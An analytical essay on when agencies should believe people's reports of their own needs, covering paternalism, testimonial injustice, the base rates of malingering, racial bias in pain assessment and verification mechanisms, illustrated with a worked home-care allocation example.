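In *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, Begon reviews accounts that focus on motive. For Jonathan Quong, a paternalistic act aims at a person's own good and stems from a negative judgement about their ability to make some decision well, even with the relevant information. He has in mind poor reasoning, weak willpower or uncontrolled emotion. For Seana Shiffrin, paternalists substitute their own judgement for someone else's because they think theirs is better, and they do so to affect that person's interests or other matters legitimately under that person's control. They needn't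 be acting for the person's good. Shiffrin's example is a park ranger who stops a difficult climb because an accident would leave the climber's spouse grief-stricken. According to Begon, few philosophers agree with Shiffrin that this is paternalistic.

| Case | Dworkin | Quong | Shiffrin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency thinks Ben is lying about his pain and saves the hours for Ana | No | No | No |
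| The agency won't give Ana cash because it thinks she would spend it in ways that harm her | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| The ranger stops the climb for the spouse's sake | No | No | Yes |
| A carer washes Ana against her will because the agency thinks she is neglecting her health | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agency that suspects Ben of exaggerating thinks he is pursuing his own interests at Ana's expense, so it isn't doubting his ability to look after them. Even Shiffrin's broader definition of paternalism doesn't cover the agency's refusal, because the shared budget isn't Ben's to control. Doubting a report is closer to paternalism when the person is suspected of being sincere but mistaken. A doctor who thinks an anxious patient misjudges her own pain, and withholds a strong painkiller for her own good, meets Quong's conditions.

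Believing a report without counting it may or may not be paternalistic. The agency may leave out evening company because it thinks clients should arrange their own social lives, which implies nothing about how well Ben arranges his. But it may also refuse because it thinks he needs a push to make friends. That seems much like refusing to help someone put up shelves because you think they ought to learn carpentry, which Shiffrin considers paternalistic.

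The agency can be paternalistic even if it is only declining to give something. Quong describes refusing to lend someone £50 for fear that they will spend it on heroin. The lender is entitled to keep the money, but the refusal is still paternalistic. Dworkin is less sure about such cases. He imagines a father who distrusts one child's financial sense and leaves her share to a sibling to manage for her. She had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say that he interfered with her liberty.

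Demanding proof of Ben's pain before giving him Ana's hours isn't paternalistic on any of these accounts. It would be paternalistic for the agency to make Ana see a counsellor before accepting that she didn't want help. A soft paternalist, who would interfere only to make sure that a choice is informed and voluntary, could defend that requirement. John Stuart Mill's example is stopping a man at a damaged bridge to find out whether he knows about the damage. Begon warns that people can use such checks as a pretext for limiting the choices of groups they already mistrust.

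### Protecting other claimants

The agency's obvious defence is that it discounts Ben's report to be fair to Ana. Even strict anti-paternalists allow this. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2020) describes an ideal on which economists should override a person's own view of what she wants only insofar as this serves other people's interests. Giving Ana the hours she needs clearly meets that condition.

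But motives are often mixed. The agency may want to protect Ana and also believe that too much help makes clients lazy. Dworkin himself asks whether "only because" is too strict a condition for such cases. Peter de Marneffe, whom Begon discusses, objects to motive-based definitions for a related reason. If only the motive matters, an agency is not paternalistic when it acts on a weak non-paternalistic reason, but it is paternalistic when it has an excellent non-paternalistic reason and acts from a paternalistic motive instead.

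Suppose Cleo goes away for a week and her 2 hours will go unused unless Ben gets them. If the agency still refuses to give him the hours because they would make him lazy, fairness wasn't its only reason. The agency might also refuse in order to deter exaggeration in later weeks, but that would be another way of protecting Ana.

A fair motive doesn't make the refusal any less insulting if Ben was telling the truth. The political philosopher Jonathan Wolff, whose work is discussed in *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?* (Firth 2013), notes that people who constantly have to justify their claims may feel that nobody trusts them. David Enoch's view of paternalism suggests a partial answer. He argues that believing what the evidence strongly indicates about someone doesn't wrong them, and that the paternalist goes wrong by acting on it. By the same reasoning, an agency with good evidence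 that Ben exaggerated doesn't disrespect him by believing it. But it often knows only that some claimants exaggerate, which is weak evidence about Ben. Sending a nurse to everyone at least avoids accusing him in particular.

### Help that Ana doesn't want

If Ana refuses a carer because she doesn't want a stranger in the bathroom, fairness gives the planner no reason to insist, since Ben and Cleo could use the hours she turns down. An objective list does give the planner a reason, and here it can be paternalistic in the strict sense. But the planner could accept the theory and still leave her alone.

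The planner could soften the list by counting making one's own decisions as a further good. Suppose it gives being clean 5 points and controlling one's own bathroom 7. It would then leave Ana alone, but it would send the carer if a skin infection raised the value of being clean to 8. Daniel Groll, another philosopher in Begon's review, thinks a competent patient can rightly resent a doctor who merely weighs her wishes against other considerations, even if the doctor follows them. He thinks her will should settle the matter. On that view, adding autonomy to the list improves the planner's decisions but leaves them paternalistic.

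Capability objectives are easier to defend, because Ana can decline an opportunity, but they may still be paternalistic. Shiffrin thinks it can be paternalistic to give people options they have asked not to have, perhaps because they fear temptation. The budget is also limited, so if the agency spends 3 of Ana's 8 hours teaching her to cook because the ability is good for her, she can ignore the lessons, but she can't use those hours for the help she wanted.

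### When everyone would prefer something else

A planner can also violate the Pareto principle by choosing one option when everyone it serves strictly prefers another. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, proved that any standard that doesn't depend solely on people's utilities will lead to this in some possible situations. The proof assumes that the planner can score every state of the world, and that a small change in the amount of a certain good changes the score only slightly.

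The home-care agency can illustrate the reasoning with two plans that cost the same:

1. A carer can wash Ana every morning or take her to the park. She likes the two plans equally, and neither affects Ben or Cleo.
2. The planner values cleanliness beyond what Ana cares about it, so it scores the washing plan 10 and the park plan 9.
3. Someone offers each client £1 if the agency chooses the park. All three now strictly prefer the park plan.
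4. If each pound adds 0.01 to the score, the park plan reaches only 9.03, and the planner still chooses washing.

The same construction works against any standard that counts something besides utility. Such a standard must sometimes give different scores to two states even though each person is equally well off in both. Adding a small enough benefit for everyone to the lower-scoring state then produces the conflict.

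In a reply to critics, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) confirm that they mean the result to cover capabilities. The critics had accepted the result for decisions within a society whose members' preferences are taken as given. They disputed a broader claim about whether different societies could use different formulas, which hardly matters to one care agency.

The result matters for the kind of help each person gets, but not for how the agency divides 12 hours among people who all want more, because any change that pleases Ben takes time from somebody else. It also doesn't apply to a planner who uses washing and dressing only as evidence of what people want. A planner who used the list only to break exact ties would be exempt too, because that violates the assumption about small changes, but then the list would hardly ever matter. If utility means preference satisfaction, the result does apply to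 a hedonist planner, who would put all three clients into Nozick's experience machine even if all three would rather stay out.

In the park example, the possibility of exaggeration doesn't justify discounting Ana's testimony. She has little reason to lie about which plan she prefers, since a false answer could get her the one she likes less. A believer in objective lists can reply that people may unanimously want something bad for them, and that the planner should then give up the Pareto principle. Kaplow and Shavell's proof doesn't rule this out, but it means the planner can't keep both the objective list and the Pareto principle.

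### Reasons to defer to people about their own good

Someone who rejects preference satisfaction as a theory of welfare can still defer to people's preferences. Thoma gives two reasons to do so even if people are sometimes wrong about their own good: the value of autonomy, and humility about how much anyone knows about what is good for someone else. A third reason comes from the social contract tradition, in which institutions must be justifiable to each citizen.

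Hédoin (2015), in *Normative Economics and Paternalism*, likewise separates the claim that people know best what is good for them from the claim that they should be free to decide. Experiments in behavioural economics cast doubt on people's judgement, but they don't weaken the ethical case for letting people decide.

These reasons support accepting Ana's refusal of a carer, but they give much less support to accepting Ben's report of 10. Humility about what is good for Ben is no reason to believe his report, because he may know the truth and be hiding it. His autonomy gives him authority over his own life, but not over Ana's hours. An agency can therefore defer to clients about what kind of help suits them and still check how much they need.

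Deference also gets harder once a planner starts correcting preferences. Hédoin, citing the economist Mozaffar Qizilbash, notes that the way preferences adapt to circumstances could by itself lead a planner to recommend some form of paternalism. A planner who gives Ana what she would want if she were better informed has to decide what that would be, and may substitute its own opinion. Begon adds that planners need good reason before dismissing marginalised people's wishes as mere adaptations.

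Even an accurate guess about what a person would want if she were ideally informed may be useless. Thoma imagines someone who would have no desire to read or learn if she already knew everything publicly available. We can't infer from this whether she should read now, when she doesn't know it all.

Thoma defends a more cautious method, which the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed. The planner discards only choices that are clearly mistakes, then counts one option as better for a person only if she never chooses the other when both are available. Suppose Ana asks for morning visits by phone but evening visits on the paper form, and neither answer is a clear mistake. The planner would treat her preference as undetermined instead of deciding which answer reflects what she truly prefers. The agency still has to pick a time, but it can't claim that Ana truly prefers that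 time.

### Disbelief that comes from prejudice

A discount changes people's hours only if it is larger for some than for others, so a lot depends on how the agency decides whom to doubt.

Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, uses that term for cases in which a hearer's prejudice leads them to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her central example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury disbelieves. Fricker thinks such treatment wrongs people as knowers, apart from any other harm it does them. If a prejudiced assessor halves Ana's reported weight of 4, she loses 2 of her 8 hours, and the assessor has also dismissed her knowledge of her own life because of who she is.

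None of this requires a paternalistic motive. The assessor may have no interest in Ana's good and sincerely believe that he is protecting Ben and Cleo. A fair aim is therefore a good defence against the charge of paternalism, but no defence against this one.

An honest person can also fail a symptom test without anyone being prejudiced, which is a serious harm but not testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. A harder case is an agency that discounts every report from one district because its accurate records show that exaggeration is more common there. "Prejudice" may be the wrong word, since the agency is following its evidence. But it still seems unfair that an honest resident loses hours because of what her neighbours did, when she can't do much about it.

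### Having to prove one's misfortune

People can also suffer an indignity even when the agency believes them completely. Wolff describes someone who is out of work when jobs are plentiful. To get help under a scheme that compensates people for bad luck, he has to show that he has tried to find work and that nobody wants what he can do. Wolff, quoted by Firth, writes of "how demeaning it must be" to admit this to oneself and then convince others of it.

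In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson similarly attacks luck egalitarianism, the view that justice should correct for disadvantages people aren't responsible for. According to TheCollector's *Elizabeth Anderson*, she imagines the letters that a State Equality Board would send with its payments. In one, the board tells recipients, in effect, that they are getting extra money because their talents are worth so little on the market. She thinks anyone with self-respect would be insulted.

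Firth replies that people feel ashamed only of lacking something they think they need to have value as a person. In an ideal egalitarian society, nobody would think that a person's value depended on marketable talent, so revealing a lack of it wouldn't be shameful. This is a reasonable answer to Wolff, who claimed that the shame would persist even in such a society. It is little help to present-day claimants, such as the Mexican families who were apparently too embarrassed to admit that they had no toilet.

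Wolff preferred unconditional benefits because of the conflict between fairness and respect. In the home-care example, each client would get 4 hours with no assessment, for a total benefit of 8.32 instead of 9.70. If the humiliation of being watched struggling with their buttons reduced each client's benefit by more than 0.46 units, the agency would do better to skip the assessment. Ben would gain roughly 0.46 units from having 3 hours and 10 minutes of care instead of 2 hours. Wolff might not accept weighing humiliation against care in this way, since people can think that an institution owes them respect even when disrespect would be efficient. In later work he considered gentler methods, such as sensitive interviews combined with counselling.

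### Which objective risks which wrong

A preference-satisfaction objective seldom gives a planner reason to override Ana about her own life, unless it corrects her preferences first. If it also counts other people's wishes about her, the planner could send a carer to wash Ana because her sister's wish for this is stronger than Ana's objection. That wouldn't be for Ana's good, so Dworkin and Quong wouldn't call it paternalistic, but it resembles the ranger's decision to stop the climb. Caps and budgets have an advantage here because they let the planner limit exaggeration without judging anyone's honesty.

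Testimonial injustice is hardest to correct under a hedonic-state objective. If a nurse's prejudice makes her think Ana is exaggerating her pain, Ana may have no evidence that could change the nurse's mind. A hedonist planner can also be paternalistic, for instance by pressing strong painkillers on someone who would rather bear the pain and keep a clear head.

With a short objective list, a second nurse can watch Ana dress and correct a mistake the first nurse made. Indicators can still disadvantage a whole group without anyone being prejudiced, as the MELD score's use of creatinine did to women. The greater risks are that the planner will impose help for Ana's own good and that the inspection will humiliate her.

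A planner who uses a capability standard has less reason to impose anything on people, but claimants may have to fail at a task in front of a nurse who still doubts them.

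## What truthful sufferers lose when testimony is discounted

Suppose Ana's condition leaves no visible sign. She can wash and dress, but the pain afterwards keeps her in bed for most of the day, and her true need weight is still 4. The nurse sees her button her clothes and gives her a 1. Ben and Cleo also get a 1, so each person gets 4 hours and the total benefit falls from 9.70 to 8.32. The split and the loss are the same as when all three wrote 10, although this time nobody has lied.

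Only Ana loses. Her benefit falls by 2.77, while Ben and Cleo each gain 0.69. A second visit would probably correct the score if the nurse had merely caught her on a good morning, but every nurse will give a condition that never shows a 1, however often they visit.

Ben can't gain anything by lying to this nurse, so her assessment resists exaggeration completely, yet it misses the greatest need among the three. Resisting exaggeration and recognising hidden suffering are separate requirements, and a rule can meet either one without the other. The true total benefit under three rules looks like this:

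| Rule | All honest, Ana's need visible | All honest, Ana's need hidden | Ben writes 10, Ana's need visible | Ben writes 10, Ana's need hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take people's word | 9.70 | 9.70 | 6.51 | 6.51 |
| Rely on the nurse | 9.70 | 8.32 | 9.70 | 8.32 |
| Split equally | 8.32 | 8.32 | 8.32 | 8.32 |

If Ana's need is hidden, the nurse does no better than an equal split. Assuming Cleo stays honest, taking people's word then gives a higher total on average unless Ben is more than about 43% likely to lie.

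### What a check does to 1,000 applicants

Most checks detect only some hidden suffering. Suppose 1,000 people apply for help intended for severe suffering. Of these, 100 suffer severely, and all of them say so. Of the other 900, 30% (270 people) falsely say so. Only 100 of the 370 claims are true, so without other evidence, a person who claims to suffer severely has a 27% chance of doing so.

The agency introduces a check that passes 80% of the true claims and rejects 90% of the false ones:

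| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering severely | 80 | 20 |
| Claiming falsely | 27 | 243 |

The chance that a claimant suffers severely rises to 75% after a pass and drops to 8% after a fail. An official who suspects everyone who fails will be right in about 12 cases out of 13, but will also treat one in five real sufferers as a probable liar.

Suppose the agency has £370,000 to divide equally among the claims it accepts. Without the check, each claimant gets £1,000. With it, those who pass get about £3,460, so 80 sufferers gain £2,460 each and 20 lose £1,000 each. Many people would accept that trade, but it gets worse as false claims become rarer:

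| Share of the 900 who claim falsely | Claims that are true | People who fail but are telling the truth | False claims stopped per sufferer refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 5% | 20 |
| 30% | 27% | 8% | 12 |
| 10% | 53% | 20% | 4 |
| 5% | 69% | 33% | 2 |
| 1% | 92% | 71% | 0.4 |

In the bottom row, most of the people the agency turns away are telling the truth. With the same £370,000, the 80 sufferers who pass gain about £1,180 each, and the 20 who fail lose about £3,390 each.

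Whether the check does more harm than good depends on how bad it is to refuse a sufferer compared with accepting a false claim. If refusing a sufferer is no worse, the check does more harm than good only when fewer than about 2.5% of the 900 lie. If it is ten times as bad, that threshold rises to about 25%.

Who the 20 are also matters. If the check misses people at random, a second check of the same quality would pass 16 of them, along with 24 more false claims. If instead the check detects every visible condition and no invisible ones, the 20 all have invisible conditions. Its detection rate would still be 80%, but repeating it would help none of them.

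### How common exaggeration is

Experts disagree about how many claims are false. *Invalid Response Set, Malingering, and Related Base Rate in Psychological Injury I* (2025) describes two leading estimates for disability and legal assessments, 40% (±10 points) and 15% (±15 points). In the example, a quarter of the people who failed the check would be telling the truth if 40% of claims were false, but more than half would be if 15% were false.

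Researchers reach different rates partly because they count differently. Strict criteria count only people who score significantly below chance, while lenient ones count anyone who fails at least two tests, however many they took. Suppose each test wrongly fails 10% of honest people, and the results are independent. Then 1% of honest people would fail both tests if they took two, but 26% would fail at least two if they took ten. Real results are not independent, so the exact figures would differ, but taking more tests gives honest people more chances to fail. The review covered 70 studies of performance tests and seven of symptom tests, and the rates supported the lower estimate under both strict and lenient criteria, with minor variations.

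Darzi, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a pooled figure of 35%, much nearer the higher estimate, in *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees*, the review of 44 studies described earlier. They rated the evidence as low in certainty, partly because nobody had validated the criteria the studies used to identify exaggerators. They left out studies that relied only on below-chance scores, since few exaggerators score that badly. That seems reasonable, but it also excludes the studies in which honest people were least likely to be classed as exaggerators.

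Darzi and colleagues' data don't support their further conclusion that almost half of women and about a third of men may exaggerate in these examinations. The rate was 47% in studies where at least 40% of the participants were women, and 31% in studies with fewer women. They did not compare women with men, and the men in the first group of studies could account for the difference. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025), which covers 1,300 people evaluated in Kentucky, found a higher rate among men.

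*The stigmatization of patients with chronic pain due to assessed exaggeration* (Clarke, Craig and colleagues, 2025) raises another problem with the pain studies in the review. One group of researchers wrote all 11, almost entirely from the archives of a single psychology practice in the south-eastern United States. In two of the studies, the researchers describe using the same series of 772 referrals. Darzi and colleagues state that none of their cohorts overlapped, but they may well have counted some patients more than once.

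The rate also depends on who sends people for testing. In the Kentucky practice, the odds of malingering were about twice as high when the opposing side's lawyers made the referral. Those lawyers may pick out the most doubtful cases, or examiners may favour whoever is paying them. The odds were also about twice as high among people who met the criteria for mental illness in three or more diagnostic categories. Some of them may have invented symptoms, but people who really are that ill would also report many symptoms.

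Official fraud figures are far lower. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that fraud accounted for 1.4% of spending on PIP, the disability benefit, in the latest financial year, up from 0.4% the year before. Most of this went to claimants who had failed to report an improvement, so the figure is a poor guide to exaggeration at the first assessment. It would also miss any claimant who deceived both the original assessor and the reviewers. Both figures could be right, because the 1.4% is a share of money paid to people who had already qualified, while the 35% is a share of people whom insurers, employers and others had sent for examination.

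DWP classes an overpayment as fraud only if the claimant could reasonably be expected to understand how the information affected their entitlement, and there is evidence or suspicion of fraudulent intent. It estimates fraud on PIP at £410 million. A further £1,030 million went to people whose needs had lessened but whom DWP would not expect to know they should report the change. An official who assumed that every PIP overpayment resulted from a lie would be wrong about roughly three-quarters of the money.

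For Disability Living Allowance, which now accepts new claims only for children, mistakes more often hurt the claimant. DWP underpaid 7 in 100 claims and overpaid 2 in 100, and attributed all the underpayments to its own incorrect decisions. These reviews check existing awards, so the figures exclude people whom DWP wrongly refused altogether.

### Pain without a marker

Chronic pain is perhaps the most common condition in which a truthful person has no physical evidence to show an assessor. According to Clarke and colleagues, assessors sometimes use tests of memory and attention instead, assuming that someone who fakes a bad memory is probably faking pain too. But pain, poor sleep and the side effects of medication can all impair thinking. Honest people in the worst pain, who have the strongest claims, could therefore be the most likely to fail these tests and lose their claims.

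Clarke and colleagues also describe "validation distress", the toll of being repeatedly disbelieved. They think it leads some patients to emphasise their suffering in order to be recognised, without meaning to deceive. The home-care example shows how a planner can create the same pressure. Suppose the agency halves a reported weight whenever the nurse finds no visible sign, and that Ben and Cleo have visible conditions. Ana honestly reports a weight of 4, but the agency counts it as 2. She gets 6 hours instead of the 8 she should have, and would have to report a weight of 8 to get the full amount.

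Reporting 8 would be an exaggeration, but it would restore the best division of the hours. If a test then revealed the exaggeration, the agency would probably take this as proof that it had been right to discount her report, even though she exaggerated because of the discount. If her scruples keep her from exaggerating, she loses 2 hours.

### Whose pain assessors underestimate

Assessors also discount some people's pain more than others'. In a study of emergency patients with broken limbs, 57% of Black patients received painkillers, compared with 74% of white patients, although both groups reported similar pain (cited in Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016, *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs*). In another study, doctors rated pain lower than the patients themselves did for 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients.

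To investigate why, Hoffman and colleagues gave 222 white medical students and residents two invented cases, a kidney stone and a broken ankle. Each participant saw one case with a Black patient and one with a white patient, and the researchers varied which patient had which condition. Participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a treatment. The researchers compared these recommendations with what most of ten experienced doctors would have prescribed. Participants also judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people. Eleven were false, including the claim that Black people have thicker skin. About half of the participants thought at least one of the false statements was possibly true.

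Participants who held more of these false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's, and their treatment recommendations were 15 percentage points less accurate for the Black patient. Those who held fewer rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher and recommended treatment equally well for both patients. Taking half a point off Ana's 4 would reduce her care by only 22 minutes, but a decision about a strong painkiller is usually yes or no, so a slightly lower estimate can change it.

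The participants were trainees judging written cases, so the experiment doesn't show how experienced doctors treat real patients. But it suggests that evidence doesn't always overcome disbelief, because the ankle case included an X-ray confirming the fracture. Averaged over all the participants, the patient's race made no significant difference to the pain ratings. An agency with a similar mix of assessors could audit its average scores, find no racial gap, and still have assessors who score every Black claimant they see too low.

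Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, repeated the experiment with two AI models, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. They too found no overall difference by race, but lower ratings for Black patients when false beliefs were present. Gemini Pro endorsed 24% of the false statements, GPT-4 9% and the human trainees 12%. The analysis linking beliefs to ratings pooled the models with the trainees, and the estimate for GPT-4 alone was too imprecise to show whether it differed from people. Both models are long out of date. The method still seems useful for testing a newer system before it allocates care, because comparing average ratings alone might not reveal this bias.

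According to *Learning to Unveil*, research has found that how trustworthy a patient's face looks also affects doctors' judgements of whether the pain is real, and that patients who look untrustworthy are less likely to get priority in emergency units. Some of this is testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. It is also a mistake from the planner's point of view, because how trustworthy someone looks is poor evidence of how much they hurt.

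### Veterans with no record of an assault

The patients in these studies were in pain when the assessor saw them, but someone whose claim depends on a past event may need a record that was never made. Self (2026), in *VA, Congress Urged to Improve Process for Evaluating Disabilities*, summarises a National Academies report from June 2026 on veterans who seek compensation for the effects of sexual assault or harassment during their service. For post-traumatic stress disorder, the VA accepts lay evidence, such as statements from relatives or signs that the veteran's behaviour changed. For other conditions, such as chronic pain, it requires evidence from military records, such as a formal report.

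Many service members don't report an assault when it happens, and the committee thinks the military's emphasis on hierarchy and team cohesion adds to their reluctance. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that no assault happened. If only a quarter of survivors had a record, requiring one would make the VA refuse 75 of every 100 genuine claimants. The committee concluded that the requirement probably causes the VA to deny genuine claims.

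Task & Purpose reports that between October 2017 and May 2022 the VA denied 27.6% of claims related to sexual trauma, compared with 18.2% of combat claims. The gap was wider for men, and wider still for Black veterans. We can't conclude from these rates alone that the VA refused more truthful people, since a higher share of false claims would produce the same gap. Veterans do have a lot to gain, as the average payment for these claims is about $2,500 a month, according to Air Force Times. But the documentation rule is a good reason to expect wrongful refusals even if false claims are no more common than elsewhere.

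The committee advised Congress to make the VA accept lay evidence as sufficient proof that the trauma occurred, whatever condition the veteran claims for. A clinician would still have to confirm that the disability is related to the trauma, and the account would have to be consistent with the veteran's service, with no evidence against it. A determined liar could probably meet these conditions, since the clinician also relies on what the veteran says. The proposal runs that risk so that the VA would stop refusing people for lack of a record they had understandable reasons not to create.

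Signs of fraud can similarly mislead officials. Task & Purpose's *VA responds to worries about new focus on ‘telltale signs’ of fraud* describes a tool that the VA planned to introduce in 2026 to scan medical forms. One warning sign is an examiner based more than 100 miles from the veteran's home. Andrew Tangen, of the association of veterans' service officers, noted that a veteran with post-traumatic stress might honestly use a distant clinic by video because local providers are short of staff. The VA said it was looking for organised fraud rings and would not reduce or deny any veteran's claim because of the tool. If it keeps to that, a false alarm will do veterans little harm.

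### Harm from the assessment itself

Truthful claimants may be worse off for being assessed, even if they pass. Between 2010 and 2013, officials in England used a new checklist, the Work Capability Assessment, to reassess about 1.03 million people on the main out-of-work disability benefit. Nearly 40% of those who appealed the initial decision won. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so this isn't the overall error rate, but it represents a lot of mistakes.

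In *'First, do no harm'*, Barr, Taylor-Robinson and colleagues (2015) compared 149 local areas where reassessment had progressed to different extents. For every 10,000 people reassessed, they found about 6 additional suicides (plausible range 2 to 9) and 2,700 more reported cases of mental health problems. Across England, that would mean about 590 additional suicides, or 5% of the total.

Because this ecological study compares areas rather than individuals, it can't show that the people who died were among those reassessed. Poorer areas had more reassessments and might have been getting worse for other reasons, so Barr and colleagues adjusted for deprivation, unemployment, wages, local spending and earlier trends. They also found no link with heart conditions or with suicides among people over 65, whom the policy didn't affect. These are good tests, although anything else that hurt mainly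 people of working age, such as other benefit cuts, could produce the same results. *Personal independence payments among people who access mental health services* rightly argues that without data on individuals nobody can tell whether the link is causal. But the possible harm, 220 deaths even at the bottom of the researchers' range, is grave enough to count against mass reassessment before anyone has settled the question.

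Barr and colleagues also couldn't separate the stress of assessment from the effect of losing money. *The impact of Disability Insurance reassessment on healthcare use* (Badji, Kavanagh and Petrie, 2023) offers some evidence on this from Australia, which in 2014 reassessed disability recipients under 35 against stricter criteria. The researchers compared how prescriptions changed among people on either side of the age limit. They found that reassessment increased prescriptions of drugs for the nervous system, a category that includes antidepressants, and suggest that it may have harmed people's mental health even when they lost no income. Some recipients may instead have gone to their doctors for evidence to support their claims and been prescribed treatment they already needed.

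If the stress itself does harm, the agency in the earlier example has underestimated the harm its check does. It counted only the 20 sufferers the check wrongly refused, but all 100 had to go through it.

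## Combining testimony, checks and preferences

Assessing fewer people does less of this harm, and an agency often can't assess everyone anyway. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the charity GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks. Salamat and colleagues report that it distributed its supplies based on what health facilities said they needed. The US Government Accountability Office was concerned that states may have requested more supplies than they needed. A planner who can check only some claims has to choose which ones to check and decide how to handle the rest.

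### Claims that start an inquiry

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, worked out the best rule for a planner who has one indivisible thing to give away, can't charge for it, and can pay to learn a claimant's true need. Suppose the agency has a single place in a rehabilitation unit. Ana, Ben and Cleo all want it, and for this example each person's need is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. An assessment reveals it exactly, but costs the agency as much as 0.8 points of need. The best rule works like this:

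1. The agency names one person in advance, say Ana, who gets the place by default.
2. It asks Ben and Cleo how great their need is. If neither reports more than 4, Ana gets the place and the agency checks nobody.
3. If Ben or Cleo reports more than 4, the agency asks Ana too, and checks whoever of the three reports the greatest need.
4. That person gets the place if the check confirms the report. If it doesn't, the place goes to someone else.

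Nobody gains by lying. If Ben's need is 3 and he reports 9, either someone else reports a higher need or the agency checks him and turns him down. Ana's report matters only when someone else has made a strong claim, and then she can't get the place without a check.

The threshold of 4 comes from comparing two options. If the agency gives Ana the place unchecked, it meets a need of 5 on average. If the stronger of the other two reports is exactly 4, checking lets the agency choose between that need and Ana's, and the greater of the two averages 5.8. Subtracting 0.8 for the check leaves 5, so the agency does equally well either way. Any stronger report makes the check worthwhile. If the check cost 3.2 points instead, the threshold would be 8. Average need met, minus the cost of checking, comes out like this:

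| Rule | Check costs 0.8 | Check costs 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Always check the strongest claim | 6.70 | 4.30 |
| Default person and best threshold | 6.76 | 5.32 |

When checks are cheap, the default hardly matters, and the agency still checks someone 84% of the time. When they are expensive, checking every time is worse than a lottery, but the default rule, which checks 36% of the time, is still better than a lottery. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no rule does better than this kind, or a random mixture of such rules. If the claimants look alike in advance, as they do here, the agency can therefore choose the default person by lot without worsening the result, which would help with the complaint that it has a favourite.

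Under this rule, Ben's testimony can get his claim checked, but it can't win him the place on its own. This seems a sensible role for testimony, and it resembles the US liver board, which reviews unusual requests before they take effect. But the theory assumes that a check reveals everything. Ben-Porath and colleagues also consider a claimant who knows two things about her need, only one of which the planner can verify. The planner does best to ignore what she says about the other and assume the average for people with the same verifiable need. So if Ana's pain can't be verified, the best rule gives no weight to her account of it.

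The rule also rewards people for being hard to check. Other things being equal, the agency does best to choose as its default the person whose assessment would cost most, so Ben might gain by scattering his medical records across five clinics. The model's planner also counts the cost of an assessment to the agency but not any harm to the person assessed. If the reassessments in England and Australia did harm people, a planner who cares about welfare should include that harm in the cost of a check. Raising the cost from 0.8 to 3.2 for this reason would double the threshold, so fewer people would be assessed.

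### Unreliable checks and weak penalties

If checks are slightly unreliable, roughly the same rule is still close to the best. If they are worthless, the agency should stop asking and give the place to whoever has the greatest need on average. Unfortunately, Ben-Porath and colleagues leave open the cases in between, which probably include a check that misses one sufferer in five.

A fine for lying lets the agency check less often. If everyone values the place equally and the fine equals a quarter of that value, the agency needs to check only 80% of the time in cases where it would otherwise always check.

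*Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies a planner who learns the recipient's true need only after giving the help, and can then take back only part of the benefit. Simply helping whoever claims the greatest need fails completely, because the planner ends up choosing at random. Someone with a small need has almost no chance if she is honest, so she claims the maximum and risks the penalty. People with moderate needs then have to do the same to compete with her, and soon everyone claims the maximum.

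To prevent this, the planner has to give honest people with small needs a chance of winning. With many claimants, the best rule is to shortlist everyone who claims to be above a threshold, add a random fraction of those who say they are below it, and draw the winner by lot. Suppose 20 out of 100 applicants are above the threshold and the planner can take back half the benefit from a liar. The planner must then shortlist about half of the other 80, and someone above the threshold wins a third of the time, compared with a fifth in a plain lottery. If the planner could take back 90%, it would shortlist only 8 of the 80, and someone above the threshold would win 71% of the time. With few claimants, the planner does better to choose the strongest claim but set a minimum and maximum for what people can report.

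If the planner cannot take anything back or impose any other penalty, its only remaining option is a lottery. The regional boards that rejected heart patients' requests after the transplant were in nearly this position, unless they could punish the hospital in some other way.

An agency that gives something out repeatedly can deter lying by threatening to exclude liars from future rounds. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) describes a scheme in which the strongest claim wins each round, and the agency sometimes audits the winner afterwards and permanently excludes anyone caught overstating. Early on, exclusion would deprive a claimant of many future wins, so a small chance of an audit is enough to deter lying. Audits become more frequent towards the end, when claimants have fewer future wins to lose. With three claimants, the total loss stays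 below nine times the most that anyone could gain in a single round, however many rounds there are. The scheme still works if claimants can distort audits by a limited amount, because everyone then overstates by that amount and the order of the claims stays the same.

The scheme is mathematically impressive, but it suits allocating computing time better than allocating care. If each of three people wins a third of the time, and every win is worth at least half the maximum, the formula requires an audit of every winner once fewer than 240 rounds remain. An agency that decides weekly would have to audit every winner for more than four and a half years. The model also assumes that people's needs vary independently from round to round, but Ana is in pain every week. Few agencies would, or should, permanently refuse care to a sick person because she once exaggerated.

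### An assessed share, spent as the person chooses

Deciding how much help people get is a separate task from deciding what kind. Suppose the nurse's assessment sets the hours at 8, 2 and 2, and each client then chooses how to use their own hours. Ana might want fewer washes and a weekly trip to the park, and Ben might want company in the evenings.

Clients have no reason to lie about these choices as long as one person's choice doesn't limit another's. Ben gets 2 hours whatever he asks for, and if he claims to prefer mornings when he wants evenings, he just gets a time he doesn't want. If an hour in the form a client prefers does as much good as 1.25 hours in the form the agency would have picked, total benefit rises from 9.70 to 11.04.

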